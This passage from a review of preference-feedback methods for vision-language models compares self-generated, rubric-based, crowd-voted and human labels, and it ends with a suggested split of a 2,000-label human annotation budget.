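POPE now barely distinguishes between good models. Most of the models that Amirloo and colleagues trained scored between 86% and 88%, and they noted the same plateau in many of the leading models of the time. When they examined 100 answers marked wrong, they found that the official answer was itself wrong or debatable in about 20. For example, one question asks whether a picture shows a car, but some people would call the vehicle a truck. If that share is typical, a model scoring 87.5% loses about 2.5 points to wrong or debatable official answers. Object HalBench also leaves little room to measure further improvement, since the self-trained OmniLMM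 has an error in only 4.5% of its answers, or about 14 of 300.

### Results on newer models

Much of the evidence for preference training comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that Yu, Xu and colleagues still used in December 2025. Using the same model makes papers easier to compare, but a weak model has more room to improve. All the preference datasets in the CSR paper raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score, while all three in the study by Amirloo and colleagues lowered the score of the stronger LLaVA-1.6.

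Several of the studies described earlier used models released in 2025:

| Model | Feedback | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Agreement among its own answers | Mathematics average up from 49.5% to between 51.2% and 53.2% | Known answers: 51.7% to 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DPO on its own captions, ranked by a small judge | CHAIR-S down from 44.6 to 39.0 | Random pairs: 41.2 |
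| Qwen3-VL-2B, 4B and 8B | Answers computed by a program | Average of ten benchmarks up by 2.3 to 3.2 points | Earlier self-training methods: at most 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Checks of the objects in its own captions | Captions with a confirmed false object down from 54 of 500 to none | Caption length: down 3% |

The first row has the most informative control, because the same training with known answers did only slightly better. However, the method made the model worse when the questions were too hard. In the second row, the judge's labels beat random ones by 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 captions, which is too few to rule out chance.

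The last row has the strongest result on hallucination. Even with no errors found in 500 captions, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and the check covers only objects. The labels in the third row come from a fixed program, so that result shows that these models can still improve, but not that their own judgement is enough.

None of the four comparisons uses an equal number of human preference pairs. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Thawakar and colleagues report that a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, gained an average of 1.5 points from its own questions and answers.

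## Choosing which human labels are still worth buying

Self-generated feedback is most reliable when the model can check an answer against the image, as with "there is a fork on the table." But suppose a parent uploads a child's painting and asks what to say about it. One answer lists the mistakes in perspective, and the other starts by praising the colours. If both are accurate, checking their claims gives them the same score. Choosing between them requires a judgment about tact, which the model can't check against the image.

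The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction in describing how an open model with 10 billion parameters was trained. The training rewards correctness on tasks with a known answer and uses a preference model for the rest. Many requests involve both kinds of task. If someone photographs a medicine label, the dose can be checked, but there is no known answer for how strongly to urge them to see a doctor. Questions of safety and cultural fit also have no known answer until someone chooses a rule for the model to apply.

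### Rubrics in place of labels

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. If rubrics can express preferences, people need to state each preference only once, and a model can apply it to thousands of pairs of answers.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, created a separate rubric for each question. They had four models answer a large pool of questions and kept those on which the models disagreed. Several leading reasoning models drafted a rubric for each remaining question, and the researchers merged the drafts, keeping the criteria that most drafts shared. If a dataset had trustworthy human answers, the drafting model saw the answer and checked that the answer met every essential criterion. This produced 300,000 questions with rubrics, using some human reference answers but no human preference labels.

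Each criterion $k$ has a reference answer and a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 3, and is either essential or additional. A judge gives an answer a credit $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. It does this three times, and the median counts. The total is

$$r(y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k$$

In an invented example, a question asks when sales peaked in a chart. The essential criterion is naming May (weight 3), and the additional criteria are reading the value correctly (2) and giving the unit (1). A fully correct answer scores 6. An answer that names June, gets the value roughly right and omits the unit scores 1, as partial credit for the value. The difference of 5 is the smallest that Yu and colleagues accept for a preference pair.

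They tested the rubrics on five sets of labelled pairs. Two were the judge benchmarks described earlier, which mostly test correctness. The other three record human preferences: MLLM-as-a-Judge, and votes from two public websites, which Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, and *WildVision* (2024) describe. The table gives the judges' accuracy:

| | Qwen3-VL-30B, plain | With rubrics | Qwen3-VL-32B, plain | With rubrics | GPT-5.4, plain |
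|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8% | 82.1% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| VisionArena votes | 74.1% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| WildVision votes | 72.5% | 73.9% | 71.8% | 74.0% | 69.8% |

Yu and colleagues emphasize that rubrics raise the 30-billion-parameter judge to GPT-5.4's level on average. This judge gains 6 and 8 points on the first two rows, but an average of only 0.4 points on the three sets of human preferences, where the other judge gains 0.1. The rubrics also contain reference answers from stronger models, so part of the improvement on correctness may come from those answers rather than from the rubric format.

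The small effect on human preferences is partly due to the design. The drafting prompt instructs the model to write criteria based on facts and avoid subjective ones, which rules out most of what matters about the child's painting. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether rubrics could express taste.

The benefits for training were modest too. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B write 32 answers per question and used rubrics to choose the pairs for DPO. The average score on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning rose from 81.1 to 82.7. Choosing pairs by whether the final answer was correct lowered the average from 81.1 to 75.8. That drop is surprising, since rewarding known answers usually helps, so the 1.6-point gain over the original model is a safer measure of the rubrics' value than the gap of almost 7 points between the two methods.

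*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, makes more use of exact checks. A program scores the criteria that have definite answers, and a model judge scores the rest. Before the program checks a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, so it can't copy it. On three training sets, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. These small differences are less certain because the researchers picked the best saved version of each model by its score on the same benchmarks.

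Two other papers address what fact-based rubrics leave out. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, found that text-only judges agreed more closely with human preferences when a model wrote the criteria from several roles instead of one generic viewpoint. The roles still come from a model, so they may miss what a particular group of users cares about. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from labelled preference pairs. A model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair, and a verifier checks whether each supports the original choice. This could make a small number of human labels more useful, because each label yields a written reason that applies to other pairs.

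### What users' votes reward

Some human preference data is free. VisionArena contains 230,000 conversations between users and vision-language models, but only 30,000 of them include a vote. In those, a user uploaded an image, saw answers from two unnamed models, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

About 14,000 people cast these votes in 2024 on a free site that needed no registration. Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and questions that most users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. Medical images, maps and requests from people who need help seeing are rare. The researchers also removed images with human faces and conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content. The votes therefore provide little evidence about how to describe a person tactfully or when to refuse a dangerous request.

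On ordinary requests, the votes are about as reliable as expert labels. In a sample of 100 comparisons, users agreed with doctoral students 72% of the time, ignoring ties, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. The plain Qwen3-VL-30B judge matched 74% of VisionArena votes, close to the students' 72%, though on different comparisons. This may also explain why rubrics added so little, and suggests buying more votes of the same kind would not help much.

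To measure what besides accuracy wins votes, Chou and colleagues added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(q_A-q_B+\gamma^{\top}z\big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much each difference counts. Length had by far the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework questions and 0.46 for captions. When two models are equally strong, one unit of the paper's normalized length difference gives the longer answer a 61% chance of winning for captions and a 55% chance for homework questions.

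Users called both answers bad in 31% of homework comparisons but only 11% of caption comparisons. Chou and colleagues suspect that when both captions are acceptable, users choose by style. Longer captions may contain more useful detail, so the length effect may not be entirely bias. Either way, a judge trained on the raw votes would learn to prefer long captions.

The conversations without votes are also useful. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on 100,000 of them, with answers from the strongest models on the site. The resulting model scored 56.9 on WildVision's benchmark of user preferences, compared with 47.2 for Meta's instruction-tuned version, but it scored lower on MMMU, with 43.0% to Meta's 50.7%. The comparison is loose because Meta used over 30 times as much data, but a model can clearly please users more even if it knows less.

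WildVision has about 10,000 votes, fewer than VisionArena, but its users can give reasons for their choices. A reason can show whether a voter preferred an answer for its accuracy or its length, and could serve as a draft rubric criterion.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Most of the research on combining human and model labels is on text-only models. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have a language model label every pair and train a reward model on those labels. They then calculate, for each pair,

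$$\Delta=r(y_w)-r(y_l)$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits what the reward model learned from the other pairs, and a negative one means it conflicts. The researchers plot the sorted values and find the point where the curve bends. If it bends at +2, they trust labels with a $\Delta$ above +2 and reverse those below −2 without asking anyone. People start labelling at −2, where errors are common but the right answer is less obvious. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted ones, and repeat the process.

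On chatbot answers and summaries, this approach matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. At that rate, 2,000 human labels would be enough for about 30,000 pairs.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict which mixture of human and model labels would produce the best reward model. They used 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label. Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench, a text benchmark, than those trained on labels from either source alone. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

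*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking people about near-ties, where the reward model gives both answers almost the same score. But people may disagree about these pairs too. The abstract of a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, attributes much of the disagreement among annotators to differing viewpoints rather than mistakes. If 60% of users prefer one answer, a majority of five votes will favour it only 68% of the time. For such pairs, recording how the votes split makes more sense than forcing a single label.

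Not every uncertain pair needs a human label. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes sending such pairs to a stronger model instead. This is reasonable for judging facts, where the stronger model probably sees or knows more, but less so for the tastes of a particular audience.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on images, and images add a risk. Suppose the labelling model always accepts the claim that a fork is beside a plate, even when the image shows no fork. The reward model learns the same error, so $\Delta$ is large and no person is asked to label the pair. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 30 checks for 30,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted labels were wrong, even 30 checks would find no errors about a fifth of the time.

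Filtering human labels by model agreement removes mistakes, but it also removes labels from people who wanted something that the models don't recognize as better. To train their judge, Chen and colleagues combined seven preference datasets, four of them with mainly human labels. They kept a pair only if three large models all agreed with its label, which left 77.6% of the pairs. Some of the discarded pairs would be worth showing to more people.

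### Safety judgements about images

A question and a photograph can each be harmless but harmful together. "How do I open this?" is an ordinary question when the photograph shows a jar, but may not be when it shows a neighbour's front door. People should decide which combinations are harmful, and a model can then help apply their decisions.

Human safety labels for images are scarce. MM-RLHF includes some, and training on the whole dataset made unsafe answers much rarer. Chen and colleagues note that the labels in SPA-VL, a large set of image-safety preferences, come from AI feedback. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on GPT-4V's ratings of safety questions showed that a model can learn a good deal about safety from another model's labels. Nobody seems to have compared equal numbers of human and model safety labels on images.

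The evidence for buying human labels is therefore indirect. In text-only experiments, Miranda and colleagues got results that favoured human labels on moderately sensitive prompts, and the judge that Lin and colleagues trained without human labels stayed far below chance on safety pairs. But people often disagree about such answers, so one person's label is not very reliable.

### What developers disclose

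Reports on recent open models describe automatic feedback in some detail but barely mention human feedback. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a final training stage meant to make answers helpful, accurate and suitable in style. Rules score the tasks with definite answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 grades answers to the other tasks against a reference. The report mentions manual annotation of the questions for reasoning tasks, but its account of this stage includes no mention of human preference labels.

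STEP3-VL-10B's training includes a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, with prompts from VisionArena, similar datasets and internal collections. A judge model compares each answer with one from a stronger internal model, and penalties also apply to invented references and overconfident claims. The stage runs for 300 iterations, each with 512 prompts and eight answers per prompt. This produces about 1.2 million answers, far too many for people to grade. The developers don't disclose whether people labelled any of the comparisons used to train the judge.

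*A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other 2025 models only briefly. Seed1.5-VL combines human feedback with automatic verifiers, and MiMo-VL uses a mixture of rewards. The survey doesn't give the number of human labels for either.

Because of these gaps, a builder can't copy a proven ratio of human to model labels from the reports. The developers may still have bought preference labels, and the judges may have learned from human preferences in their earlier training.

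### A budget for 2,000 labels

Suppose a builder has already generated 30,000 preference pairs with a general-purpose model and has money for 2,000 human labels, each recording one person's choice between two answers. The split below is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| Purpose | Labels | How to spend them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the result | 500 | One vote on each of 500 pairs, comparing the model before and after training |
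| Safety | 600 | Three votes on each of 200 pairs |
| Tastes of the builder's own users | 500 | One vote and a short reason on each of 500 pairs of similar length |
| Doubtful factual labels | 200 | One vote on each pair that a stronger judge can't settle |
| Audit of confident labels | 200 | One vote on each of 200 random pairs that the automatic system trusts |

Human votes are still worth buying for testing. With 500 votes, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, just enough to tell a 55% win rate from a tie. These votes must stay out of training. They also show how well the judge ranks this policy's answers, which a benchmark may not show. In Li and colleagues' caption tests, the judge with the lower benchmark score made the better choices.

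**Safety.** Two people agreed 69% of the time on the unsafe prompts in VLFeedback. If they err independently and all response pairs are equally hard, each person picks the majority view about 81% of the time, and a majority of three does so about 90% of the time. Two hundred pairs are probably too few to train on alone, so they are mainly useful for settling the labeling rules and checking a model judge that labels many more.

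Labels of users' tastes should come from the people who will use the product, since VisionArena already offers 30,000 general votes. Matching the compared answers for length removes the strongest known influence of style. The reasons voters give can become rubrics, which matters because 500 votes (the number is a guess) may have little effect as direct training data.

**Doubtful facts.** Having people label 6 to 7% of 30,000 pairs, the rate from *RLTHF*, would use up the entire budget. Setting aside only 200 labels for doubtful facts assumes that a stronger model can settle nine in ten of these cases. The builder should check this assumption on the first few dozen.

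If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, an audit of 200 should find about ten errors, and the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A much higher rate would be a reason to fix the labelling method before training on its output.

The split of human labels should depend on the product. For a model that only reads invoices, nearly everything is checkable, so most of the safety and taste labels could go to the audit instead. An assistant for blind users needs more safety and taste labels and fewer audit labels, because public votes hardly cover its requests and its users can't easily check an answer against the image.
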